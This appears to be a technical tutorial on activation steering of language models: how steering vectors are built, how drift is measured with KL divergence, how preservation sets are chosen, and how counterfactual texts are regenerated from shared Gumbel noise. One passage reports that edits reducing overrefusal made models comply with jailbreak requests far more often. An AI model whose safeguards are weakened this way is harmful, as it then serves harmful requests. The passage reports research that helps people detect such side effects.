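# Activation editing with minimal drift: how to change one behaviour of a language model and leave the rest alone

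## What an activation edit is and how it causes drift

Activation editing, which most researchers call activation steering, changes a language model's behaviour by changing the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. It leaves the trained weights and the user's prompt unchanged. To make a chatbot flatter less, for example, someone first finds a pattern of numbers that accompanies flattery inside the model, then subtracts some of that pattern each time the model processes a token. The method takes little compute and often works, but it tends to cause drift, which is any unintended change outside the behaviour that the edit targets. The less flattering chatbot may become terser, for instance, or more likely to refuse a request.

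### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which the vector at one position takes in information from earlier positions, and then an MLP step, in which a small network transforms the vector at each position separately. Each step adds its result to the vector it received. If h is the vector entering a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling, the attention step produces g = h + attention(h), and the next layer receives g + MLP(g). Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

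An activation, written h, is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer. In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, h has 1,600 entries. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into next-token probabilities. The software draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token.

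### The additive edit

The simplest edit adds the same vector to the activations at one layer:

h' = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is the edit strength; a negative α reverses the edit's direction. The remaining layers process h' as they would have processed h.

To find v, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran a model on two short prompts, "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted the "Hate" activations at a chosen layer from the "Love" activations. This was meant to cancel whatever the two prompts share. When they added the difference to the model's activations, it continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of an insult. They built another vector by subtracting the activations for a blank prompt from those for "weddings". Adding it at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions containing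 wedding words from about 2% to over 90%.

One pair of prompts makes for a noisy vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over many pairs:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(promptᵢ, positive answer) − h(promptᵢ, negative answer)]

This equals the mean activation over the positive examples minus the mean over the negative ones, so it is usually called the difference of means. Each of their pairs was a multiple-choice question written twice, once ending with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other letter. They tried the vectors on Meta's Llama 2 chat models. When they added the sycophancy vector with a multiplier of 2, the 7-billion-parameter model praised a user's plan to eat nothing but dessert, and when they subtracted it, the model declined to recommend the diet. They kept the multiplier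 α small because human readers and GPT-4 rated the writing worse at larger values.

A difference of means, however, contains every average difference between the two sets of prompts, including some that have nothing to do with the target. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* with NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. They built vectors from questions in which A, B and C stood for those labels in that order, then shuffled which letter stood for which label and applied the same vectors. A vector that had captured the meaning "expected" should have favoured that label's new letter. In all five shuffles, the old letters gained more than the intended labels did, and in two of them the preference for the intended label fell. A component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length produced 96.3%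 of the letter effect. On a different dataset of moral judgements, meaning had the larger effect, but the NormBank result shows that an edit can score well on the questions used to build it even when part of its effect is on something other than the target.

Values of α from different papers can't be compared directly, because the papers scale v differently. Turner and colleagues multiply α by the raw difference between the activations for two prompts. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) first rescales v to length one and then multiplies it by the length of the activation at each token, so α is the size of the edit as a fraction of the activation's length.

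### How it differs from other ways of changing a model

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, classify ways of changing a model's behaviour by what they modify. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights through further training, prompting changes its input, and an activation edit changes the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing that input. Switching off an activation edit restores the original model. Weight editing, which Turner and colleagues describe as targeted fine-tuning, changes selected weights, so the edit persists.

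Steering vectors can also be combined with prompting for a stronger effect. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, Panickssery and colleagues measured the probability of answers showing corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct or modify the model. The probability was 0.57 without intervention, 0.79 with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) asking for the behaviour, 0.83 with the steering vector, and 0.93 with both. Adding the sycophancy vector had little effect, and the sycophancy score fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it was meant to rise.

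Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects directly in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered one behaviour at a time in three open-weight models while scoring 67 behaviours, and found a statistically significant side effect in 33 to 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours they tested. Ostermann and colleagues, by contrast, rate activation edits as highly specific, meaning that they have little effect on other behaviours, but they based that rating on other people's reports and call it indicative.

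### Why a move along one direction shifts others

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation of why adding a vector works. According to this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares these directions to sliders, with a single activation setting thousands of them at once. The position of one slider is the dot product of the activation with a unit vector along the concept's direction.

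It is unsettled how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak one, in which some are. There are counterexamples to the strong version, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Many cases support the weak version, but evidence that one concept is linear in one model does not establish the same for another concept or another model. An edit requires only that the concept being edited behaves roughly like a direction in the layer where the edit is made.

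The directions for different behaviours overlap, so an edit meant to change one behaviour can also change another. Suppose activations had just two entries, with flattery along (1, 0), wordiness along (0.6, 0.8) and formality along (0, 1). Adding three units of flattery to the activation h = (2, 1) gives h' = (5, 1). Flattery rises from 2 to 5, as intended, and formality stays at 1 because its direction is perpendicular to flattery's. But wordiness also rises, from 2 to 3.8, because its direction partly overlaps with flattery's.

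| Direction | Before | After adding 3 units of flattery | After a corrected edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery (1, 0) | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Wordiness (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 3.8 | 2 |
| Formality (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1.25 |

In the second column of results, the reading along any other direction f changes by f·(h' − h) = α f·v, which is zero only when f and v are perpendicular. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines collateral change as this same quantity. The last column adds (3, −2.25) instead of (3, 0), which keeps wordiness fixed but changes formality. With three concepts in two dimensions, no edit here can change one concept and leave the other two unchanged. Real models have far more dimensions, but also far more concepts.

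Whether two directions are perpendicular depends on how one measures angles. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses a "causal inner product", a dot product that accounts for how the model's representations co-vary. Under this measure, concepts that can vary independently should be roughly perpendicular. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the property one would want from such a geometry, causal selectivity, which means that moving along one concept's direction leaves the probability of another concept unchanged. Lee and colleagues give two reasons for caution. The theory behind the causal inner product covers only a model's last layer, whereas edits are often made in the middle layers. And in a space with thousands of dimensions, even random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so a near-right angle between two concepts is weak evidence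 that they are independent.

A simpler test of the geometric picture is whether two overlapping directions affect each other alike, as they should since f·v equals v·f. Ong and colleagues found that they often don't. Steering Google's Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, while steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of cases. The similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, so the angle between two vectors at the layer of the edit is a poor guide to drift on its own.

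An edit can also cause drift through its effects on later computation. Later layers respond nonlinearly, so a large enough edit can activate pathways that are normally inactive. The edit also changes attention, which weights each earlier token by comparing vectors. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) note in *Don't Lose Focus* that editing the residual stream changes both vectors in that comparison. Once the edit has changed one output token, every later token has a different context.

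### Where drift appears

The target effect is the change in the behaviour that the edit is meant to alter. For the wedding vector, it is the increase in wedding talk. Measuring drift also requires a preservation set, which is a set of prompts or texts on which the edited model should act like the original. For the wedding vector, these could be sentences unrelated to weddings. Turner and colleagues used such sentences to check that GPT-2-XL still predicted ordinary text about as well as before. An investigator can then look for drift in the activations, token probabilities or finished text.

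Drift in the activations is the change from h to h' along directions other than the target. Nguyen and colleagues average the squared change over many such directions. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a higher average went with lower accuracy across six benchmarks, with correlations stronger than −0.9. The average is therefore a useful warning sign, but the correlations don't show that these shifts cause the errors, since a stronger edit would tend to raise the average and lower accuracy anyway.

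For token probabilities the standard yardstick is KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. With P for the original model's next-token probabilities and Q for the edited model's,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) · ln[P(token) / Q(token)]

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. Identical distributions give zero. Take the prompt "The meeting starts at" and pretend that only three tokens can follow. The original model gives "nine" 0.90, "ten" 0.09 and "noon" 0.01; after the edit the figures are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Then

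KL(P‖Q) = 0.90 ln(0.90/0.60) + 0.09 ln(0.09/0.30) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.10) = 0.365 − 0.108 − 0.023 = 0.234 nats.

Swapping P and Q gives 0.348. The results differ because each calculation weights tokens by their probability under the distribution that comes first. The edit made "noon" ten times more likely, but the original model rarely chose it, so the increase barely affects the first calculation. In the second, "noon" contributes 0.230. The order a paper reports therefore matters to anyone worried that an edit makes a model produce things it almost never produced before.

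A divergence near zero on the preservation set means little drift at this level. The same formula can also be used to move an edit's effect into the weights. Lu and colleagues compute the divergence at each token between a steered copy of a model and an unsteered student, and train the student to reduce it.

Turner and colleagues checked which tokens became more or less likely, which a single number cannot show. They compared log-probabilities with and without the wedding vector over about 500,000 tokens of web text. The largest increases were mainly for wedding words. The tokens whose log-probabilities fell most had no evident theme, and their decreases were smaller.

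An edit can cause different amounts of drift in activations, token probabilities and generated text. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in probability can lead to different text. A large change in an activation may have no effect if the later layers don't use that direction. Gao and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores, which depend on token probabilities, and open-ended answers could support different conclusions about what a steering vector does.

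Drift is easiest to see in text. In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) took short biographies, changed the gender in the vector that an encoder model computed for each one, and used a second model to turn the edited vector back into prose. Human readers judged 86% of the originally male biographies to be about women after one such edit, against 10% before. Other details also changed. In one biography, a Florida lawyer named Barry Wax handled "a variety of different issues". After the edit, Ms. Wax practised employment, real estate, bankruptcy and family law; after a stronger version of the edit, she worked in "all areas of family law", including child custody. Some of this is noise, because the conversion back into text is imperfect even without an edit. But the researchers also found that the model's encoding of gender includes subtle cues that correlate with it,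 well beyond names and pronouns. Whether the move to family law is drift or part of the intended change depends on what one meant by changing the gender.

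## Stating what should change and what should stay

The instruction "Make the subject a woman" leaves open whether Barry Wax's law practice may change too. The designer of an edit has to decide what may change before calculating anything, and usually writes the decision as an optimisation problem: reach the required target effect with as little drift as possible.

### Two ways to write the objective

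The constrained form fixes the target effect and minimises drift:

minimise D(edit) subject to T(edit) ≥ τ

Here T is the target effect, τ is the level the designer requires, and D is a measure of drift. For the chatbot that flatters too much, T could be the fall in the share of flattering answers, and D the average KL divergence on prompts that have nothing to do with flattery. The weighted form adds two losses instead:

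minimise L_target(edit) + w · L_preserve(edit)

L_target shrinks as the target effect grows, and L_preserve grows with drift. The weight w sets how much target effect the designer will give up to avoid a unit of drift.

An edit that minimises the weighted sum also solves the constrained problem for the target effect it reaches, because any edit with the same effect and less drift would have a smaller sum. The converse holds if each further gain in effect requires at least as much additional drift as the one before, but nothing guarantees this for a vector that passes through many nonlinear layers. A constraint lets the designer specify the desired effect directly, whereas a weight specifies only the trade-off between effect and drift, so the designer has to find the edit before knowing how much of each it produces.

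*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the weighted form. It adds vectors to the activations just before the model scores its vocabulary, chosen to maximise the expected reward minus w times KL(edited‖original), where the reward is any score of the finished response. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) puts the constraint on drift instead. It tries a list of edit strengths and keeps the largest one for which KL(original‖edited) stays under a threshold. This limits the drift in next-token probabilities but does not guarantee the target effect.

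### Choosing the measure and its direction

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best edit depends on the choice of D. The edited activation must reach a given reading on a probe, which is a linear classifier that reads a concept off the activation, while staying as close as possible to the original. If closeness is measured by straight-line distance, the best edit adds a multiple of the probe's direction. This is the ordinary additive edit, so that edit is optimal under a measure that ignores what the model does with its activations. If closeness is measured by the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after the edit, the best edit is usually different.

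KL divergence has its own complications, because it counts the intended change along with the drift. Take the prompt "He is my", which Park and colleagues use, with some invented probabilities. Two edits each raise "mother" from 10% to 90% of the combined probability of "father" and "mother":

| | Original | Clean edit | Leaky edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| father | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| mother | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
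| friend | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| boss | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| KL(edited‖original), nats | 0 | 1.05 | 0.69 |
| KL(original‖edited), nats | 0 | 1.05 | 1.44 |

The clean edit only moves probability from "father" to "mother". The leaky edit also doubles the probabilities of "friend" and "boss", which have nothing to do with the concept. KL(edited‖original) is nevertheless lower for the leaky edit. It weights each token by its probability after the edit, and the leaky edit has made both "father" and "mother" rare, so the large change between them adds little to the divergence. KL(original‖edited) is lower for the clean edit.

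Park and colleagues prove that, among edits that produce a given probe reading, the one that minimises KL(original‖edited) also minimises off-target change, under two conditions. The probe reading must fully determine the concept's probability, and the concept must be independent of everything else, so that the probability ratio of "father" to "mother" equals that of "brother" to "sister". They acknowledge that these conditions may not hold in practice. In their tests on Gemma-3-4B, the KL-based edit still caused less off-target change than the additive one. When they steered verbs towards the third person, the additive edit moved probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way, while the KL-based edit moved it from "maintain" to "maintains".

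One can also try to remove the intended change from the measure. Park and colleagues merge "father" and "mother" into a single item, "parent", and compute the divergence over the merged list. The clean edit then scores zero and the leaky one 0.38 nats. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead deletes the concept's tokens, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and compares those. The ratio of "friend" to "boss" is three to one in every column of the table, so the leaky edit also scores zero. A low score on this measure therefore doesn't rule out a leak.

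For small edits the direction of the KL divergence stops mattering. Both directions are then close to ½ δᵀGδ, where δ = h' − h and the matrix G records how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to each direction of movement. At the last layer, as Entesari and colleagues show, δᵀGδ is the variance of the edit's changes to the token scores, with each token weighted by its original probability. Raising every score by the same amount costs nothing, since it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Wang and colleagues extend G to earlier layers by working out how the later layers transform a small movement. If r is the direction in which the concept reading climbs fastest and the designer requires r·δ = ρ, the cheapest edit is

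δ = ρ G⁻¹r / (rᵀG⁻¹r)

with a small correction in practice, because G has no exact inverse. Replacing G by the identity matrix gives a plain step along r. Wang and colleagues tested the formula on verb endings, such as "run" to "runs", and compared edits that achieved the same concept change. Difference-of-means edits caused a median of 1.4 times as much off-target divergence on GPT-2 Small and 2.2 times as much on Llama-3-8B. The formula won in about 69% of the individual cases on each model, so it is an improvement on average and no guarantee for a given prompt. These figures also come from the measure that misses leaks.

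### Choosing the preservation set

Unrelated text is the easy choice for a preservation set. It can reveal general damage, such as broken grammar or lost arithmetic ability, but it is a poor test of whether behaviours close to the target have changed.

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied edits that reduce overrefusal, which is refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They tested the edited models on fluency, knowledge and mathematics, on plainly harmful requests, and on harmful requests with a jailbreak attached, which is text written to get round a model's refusals. Every method they tried reduced overrefusal while largely preserving general abilities and the refusal of plainly harmful requests. But the edited models complied with jailbreak requests substantially more often, even when the method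 was explicitly designed to preserve the refusal of harmful requests. A preservation set containing only general text and plainly harmful requests would have missed this problem.

Evaluations of steering methods often omit checks of related behaviour. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Eight included a check of fluency or general performance, one included a check of closely related behaviour, and another included a partial check of it. None included a test of whether related behaviour survives an attack.

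The best set therefore contains both unrelated text and prompts close to the target, including awkward variants of them. If the prop-knife request is included in the preservation set by mistake, the objective rewards the model for still refusing it, which contradicts the change the specification asks for. To prevent this, the designer has to decide which requests are harmless and which are harmful before optimising. Preservation examples can be used in a trained loss or more directly, as in one method that Goyal and Daumé tested. It finds a direction for overrefusal and another for proper refusal, then removes from the first whatever it shares with the second.

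### The ideal distribution

Suppose a designer could set the probability of every possible text directly, without going through activations. Let p(y) be the probability that the original model writes the text y, and q(y) the same for the edited model. Let c(y) be 1 if the text shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The original model shows the concept with probability π, and the edit must bring this to τ. The divergence then splits into two parts:

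KL(q‖p) = [τ ln(τ/π) + (1 − τ) ln((1 − τ)/(1 − π))] + [τ·KL₁ + (1 − τ)·KL₀]

KL₁ compares the edited and original distributions among texts that show the concept, and KL₀ does so among texts that don't. The requirement fixes the first bracket. The second can't be negative, and it is zero exactly when the edit leaves the relative probabilities within each group alone. So the ideal edit multiplies the probability of every text with the concept by τ/π, and that of every other text by (1 − τ)/(1 − π). In one formula,

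q(y) = p(y) exp(λc(y)) / Z, with λ = ln[τ(1 − π) / (π(1 − τ))]

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) applies the general version from information theory to language models. A designer may require average values for several features φᵢ of the text at once. If the requirements are compatible, exactly one distribution meets them with the least KL(q‖p). It is proportional to p(y) exp(Σ λᵢφᵢ(y)), or can be approximated arbitrarily closely by distributions of that form. Maximising the weighted objective, reward minus w times the divergence, gives a distribution in the same family, proportional to p(y) exp(R(y)/w). If the reward is 1 for text that contains the concept and 0 otherwise, λ is 1/w.

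Philosophers of probability call this result Jeffrey's rule. Under the rule, someone whose confidence in an event changes without reaching certainty keeps all their probabilities conditional on the event and all those conditional on its absence. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) proves that the rule minimises KL(q‖p), and *Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong* (2021) proves that it minimises KL(p‖q). Both directions give the same result here because the requirement fixes how often the concept appears in all text. In the "father" and "mother" table, the requirement fixed only the ratio between the two words, so the edit could make both rare.

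An activation edit usually can't reach this ideal. Entesari and colleagues point out that adding vectors before the last step can produce only a restricted family of distributions, which in general doesn't contain the optimum. At best, the edit produces the distribution in that family closest to the optimum.

Even retraining the weights falls short of the target distribution. Khalifa and colleagues took a GPT-2 model that wrote biographies, 7.4% of them about women, and trained it towards the ideal distribution for 50%. It reached about 36%. When they required every biography to be about a scientist and half to be about women, 75% were about scientists and 29% about women. Other objectives did worse, producing repetitive text. In an experiment on very positive text, a model trained only to satisfy a classifier wrote "Featuring the highest quality performance performance performance". Another,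 trained on the weighted objective, produced the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism in 4,418 of 10,000 samples. The ideal distribution for that objective keeps the original variety among positive texts, so the repetition arose because training did not reach that ideal.

### When concepts are correlated

Changing how often a concept appears also changes how often anything correlated with it appears, even if the distribution within each group stays the same. Suppose 20% of the biographies a model writes are about women. Half of the women and a tenth of the men are health workers, so health workers make up 18% of all subjects. If the designer raises the share of women to 80% and keeps the distribution within each group, the share of health workers rises to 42%.

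| | Original | Women raised to 80% | Health workers also held at 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in health work | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.174 |
| Other women | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.626 |
| Men in health work | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Other men | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.194 |
| Health workers, all subjects | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Health workers among women | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Health workers among men | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
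| KL(q‖p), nats | 0 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

The ideal edit for the single requirement multiplies both rows for women by 4 and both rows for men by ¼. Its KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.8 ln 4 + 0.2 ln ¼ = 0.83 nats, and the share of health workers rises from 0.18 to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. Holding that share at 0.18 requires a second exponent, which gives λ = 3.15 for women and −1.28 for health workers. The divergence then rises to 0.97 nats.

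The rise in the overall share of health workers from 18% to 42% is drift if that share should stay the same, but not if the shares among women and among men should. The middle column keeps those two shares and lets the overall share change. The last column keeps the overall share by cutting the share among women from 50% to 22% and among men from 10% to 3%. No edit can make the model write mostly about women and keep all three figures. With two requirements, the direction of the KL divergence matters again. Minimising KL(p‖q) instead would give about 20% among women and 9% among men.

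Another possible meaning is that each individual biography should keep its own profession while the gender changes. If an edit changed a random three quarters of the men in the example to women and kept every job, health workers would make up 20% of the women and 10% of the men. The divergence would be 0.99 nats, slightly more than in the last column, so minimising divergence doesn't by itself produce the edit most faithful to each text.

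Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, tested this with real biographies. They steered GPT-2-XL from male towards female subjects by matching the mean and covariance of its activations to those for women's biographies. They then asked what the edited model would have written in place of each original text. One way to answer is a counterfactual string, which reuses the random draws behind the original tokens. Pona and colleagues proposed an alternative that works with the meaning of the text:

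1. A classifier reads the profession from the original biography.
2. The method infers which random influences could have led to that profession, and works out which profession they would lead to in the edited model.
3. It samples texts from the edited model, giving more weight to those that match.

Across 250 biographies, this method changed the most likely profession in 4% of cases, compared with 40% for counterfactual strings. In one example, working token by token turned a New Jersey reporter into a woman with a law degree, while carrying the profession over produced Ms. Williams, who reports for public television. The two methods produced similar proportions of male and female pronouns, so keeping the profession did not undo the change of gender.

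The edit is the same in both cases, so the fall from 40% to 4% does not mean that it causes less drift. Pona and colleagues prove that, averaged over the random influences, their method gives exactly the edited model's own distribution. The method changes only which edited text is paired with which original. The 40% rate also does not establish that the edit shifted professions overall, since journalists who become lawyers can balance lawyers who become journalists. The experiment shows that a profession can be held fixed for each text, but someone still has to decide whether it should be.

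The argument for accepting correlated changes as a proper consequence of an edit is that the model has learned which things tend to occur together. An edit for more winter scenes ought to bring more snow, and an edit for women ought to change the pronouns. Suppressing such changes moves the model further from its original behaviour (by an extra 0.14 nats in the example) and can make the text false or odd. Suppression also gets harder as the correlation gets stronger. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) changed a concept while trying to preserve the other attributes, and varied how strongly the concept depended on them. As the dependence grew, the error rose from 0.011 to 0.206, but a classifier judged every edited sample a success, so checking only the target effect would have missed the rise.

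A change in profession can be considered drift because the correlation in the training text may be a stereotype or an accident. Somebody who asks for more biographies of women hasn't asked for more nurses. Jeffrey's rule doesn't justify the change either. According to *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* (2013), keeping the old conditional probabilities requires a judgement that they are still relevant, which the mathematics can't supply. Treating the change as drift seems better in most uses, since a person's job doesn't follow from their gender in the way that pronouns usually do. The designer should then list profession among the things to preserve, and specify whether that means the overall frequencies, the frequencies within each gender or the profession in each text.

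Even a designer who accepts correlated consequences can use the ideal distribution as a check. In the example, it predicts 42% health workers. If the edited model writes 60%, the original correlation doesn't explain the other 18 points, so they are drift on either view. Designers have reason to expect such excess, because most ways of finding a concept's direction also pick up correlated concepts, as *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) notes. Spillover also has sources other than correlation. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) steered the small model Pythia-70M with features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into many separate parts. Steering one concept significantly changed others, and this pattern changed little as the correlation between concepts in the training data rose to 0.9.

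## Measuring drift in generated text

To judge whether an edit kept a person's profession, an investigator has to know what the edited model would have written in place of a particular biography. Running the edited model on the same prompt doesn't answer this, because language models usually choose their tokens at random, so even the unedited model tends to write different texts when run twice. If the original text describes a lawyer in Florida and the edited model describes a nurse in Ohio, the change of profession could come from the edit or from chance.

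Using the same random numbers to sample from both models isolates the edit better than comparing texts in bulk or removing the randomness. Comparing thousands of texts from each model would show whether nurses had become more common, but not what happened to the lawyer. Always taking the most probable token would remove the randomness, but it would give only one text per prompt and hide any change in probability too small to alter which token ranks first.

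### Sharing the random draws

Before choosing a token, a model gives every token v in its vocabulary a score ℓ_v, the logit. The token's probability is exp(ℓ_v) divided by the sum of exp(ℓ) over the whole vocabulary. In Gumbel-max sampling, the software draws a separate random number g_v for each token, adds it to the logit, and picks the token with the largest total:

y = argmax_v (ℓ_v + g_v)

Each g_v comes from the standard Gumbel distribution and is computed as g_v = −ln(−ln u_v), where u_v is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With this noise, the method selects each token with exactly the probability that its logit implies. The selection is equivalent to a race in which token v finishes at time (−ln u_v)/exp(ℓ_v), and each token finishes first with probability proportional to exp(ℓ_v). Since ℓ_v + g_v is minus the logarithm of the finishing time, the token with the largest total is the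 one that finishes first.

All the randomness is now in the noise, which doesn't depend on the model. An investigator can therefore keep the noise and swap in the edited model's logits. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and an edit raises only the second token's logit:

| | First token | Second token | Third token | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logit | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | |
| Noise | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | |
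| Original logit plus noise | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 | First |
| After raising the second logit by 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | First |
| After raising the second logit by 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.0 | Second |

The first token originally leads by 0.3, so an edit of 0.2 does not change the text but an edit of 0.4 does. Always taking the most probable token would have given the same text in both cases, because the first token is still more probable after the larger edit, at 0.49 against 0.44.

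Over many draws, sharing the noise makes the effect of the edit much easier to see. In this example, two independent samples from the original model differ 54% of the time. Independent samples from the original model and the model with the 0.4 edit differ 56% of the time, so the edit barely shows. With shared noise, samples from the original model always match, and those from the edited model differ from them in 9.5% of cases, which is the amount by which the edit raised the second token's probability (from 0.348 to 0.444).

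### Recovering the noise behind a text

Often nobody saved the noise that produced a text. Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues worked out in 2024 how to recover suitable noise afterwards, a step they call hindsight Gumbel sampling. McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, describe the procedure and build on it. With an edited model, it runs as follows:

1. Run the original model over the text and record its logits at every position.
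2. At each position, draw noise under which the observed token wins.
3. Give the edited model the same prompt, add the recovered noise for the first position to its logits, and take the token with the largest total.
4. Append that token and repeat with the noise for the next position. If the new text outlasts the old one, draw fresh noise.

The new text is the counterfactual string. If the edit does nothing, the procedure returns the original text exactly, so any difference must come from the edit.

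In the second step, the software first draws the winning total T, which follows a Gumbel distribution shifted by ln Σ exp(ℓ) whichever token wins. It sets the observed token's noise to T − ℓ_y. It then draws noise for every other token, rejecting any value that would raise that token's total above T.

Many sets of noise lead to the same token, and recovery picks one of them at random. If we know only that the model sampled the first token in the table, there is a 15% chance that the 0.4 edit would have changed it. A single counterfactual string is therefore one draw from many possible ones, and an investigator interested in a particular text should repeat the recovery several times.

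McNichols and colleagues avoid computing Σ exp(ℓ) by requiring only that the observed token's total exceed the highest logit. The noise they draw still reproduces the original text, but their method excludes some of the noise that could have produced that text, about 18% in the three-token example. This shortcut suits their goal of keeping a rewritten text close to the original, but the exact draw is safer for measuring drift.

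### The choice of sampling mechanism

The counterfactuals depend on how the software turns probabilities into choices, and Gumbel noise is only one method. Another divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains a random number u. If the segments are ordered first, third, second, the original model in the example picks the first token when u is below 0.574, the third when u is between 0.574 and 0.652, and the second above that. The 0.4 edit moves the boundaries to 0.490 and 0.556. When u is 0.52, the original model picks the first token and the edited model picks the third, even though the edit made only the second token more likely and made the third less likely. With this method, the edit changes the choice in 16% of cases, compared with 9.5% with Gumbel noise.

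Both samplers give every token the right probability under both models. Readers therefore can't tell from any amount of the two models' text which sampler produced it, so they can't tell what the edited model "would have" written. In statistical terms, the data do not identify the mechanism. The choice of sampler affects only how edited texts are paired with originals, as in Pona and colleagues' experiment.

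The main argument for Gumbel noise is counterfactual stability, which means that a rival can replace the observed token only if the edit multiplied the rival's probability by a larger factor than the observed token's. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates this with two tokens, A and B, that have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If the sampler picks A and the probabilities then change to 0.7 and 0.3, A must remain the choice because its odds have improved. The paper also notes that the method needs very little more memory than ordinary generation.

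Stability is a sensible requirement for measuring drift because it prevents an investigator from blaming an edit for a switch that the edit gave no reason to make. With the single-number sampler, the switch from the first token to the third would count against an edit that had made the third token rarer. Stability is a reason to prefer one convention, but it does not show how any text came about. McNichols and colleagues accept this and treat the Gumbel mechanism as a modelling choice. The guarantee also covers only one token at a time. Once the two texts have diverged, the models choose in different contexts, and stability no longer ties the later tokens to the originals.

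The difficulty is smaller for someone who generates the original texts herself with Gumbel noise and saves the noise. The counterfactual is then the text her program produces from the same noise after she changes the model. This text still depends on the sampler she chose, so two laboratories can compare their figures only if they use the same one.

### Results from regenerated texts

Ravfogel and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2-XL and Llama 3 8B. They generated 500 continuations of up to 25 tokens from openings taken from Wikipedia, then regenerated them with changed versions of the models. The changes included steering, weight editing and instruction tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The method works for all of these because it needs only two sets of logits over the same vocabulary.

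Each pair of texts was compared by normalised edit distance. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, divided by the texts' length. Identical texts score 0, and texts with nothing in common score about 1.

Weight editing gave distances of 10 to 15%, even though such edits aim to change a single fact. One edit was meant to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome, but in a test only 54.6% of the counterfactuals placed it in Rome. Weight editing also changed text that had no obvious connection with the target fact. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that commonly used interventions have considerable unwanted side effects. GPT-2-XL and Llama 3 8B are old models, and the size of the effect may differ in newer ones.

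Pona and colleagues later used counterfactual strings in their test on biographies, again with GPT-2-XL. McNichols and colleagues applied the method to newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, but changed the prompt instead of the activations. To show pupils a better version of their own work, they recovered noise from a pupil's text, then reused it while prompting the model for a rewrite that deserved a particular score. They multiplied the noise by a setting β, and higher values kept the rewrite closer to the original.

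In the table, similarity is one minus the normalised edit distance, counted in characters. Score agreement measures how closely the score a grading model gave matches the score the prompt asked for. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The texts are summaries by American pupils in grades 3 to 12, and the rewriting model is Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training of the rewriting model | Similarity without replay | Similarity with replay | Score agreement without replay | Score agreement with replay |
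|---|---|---|---|---|
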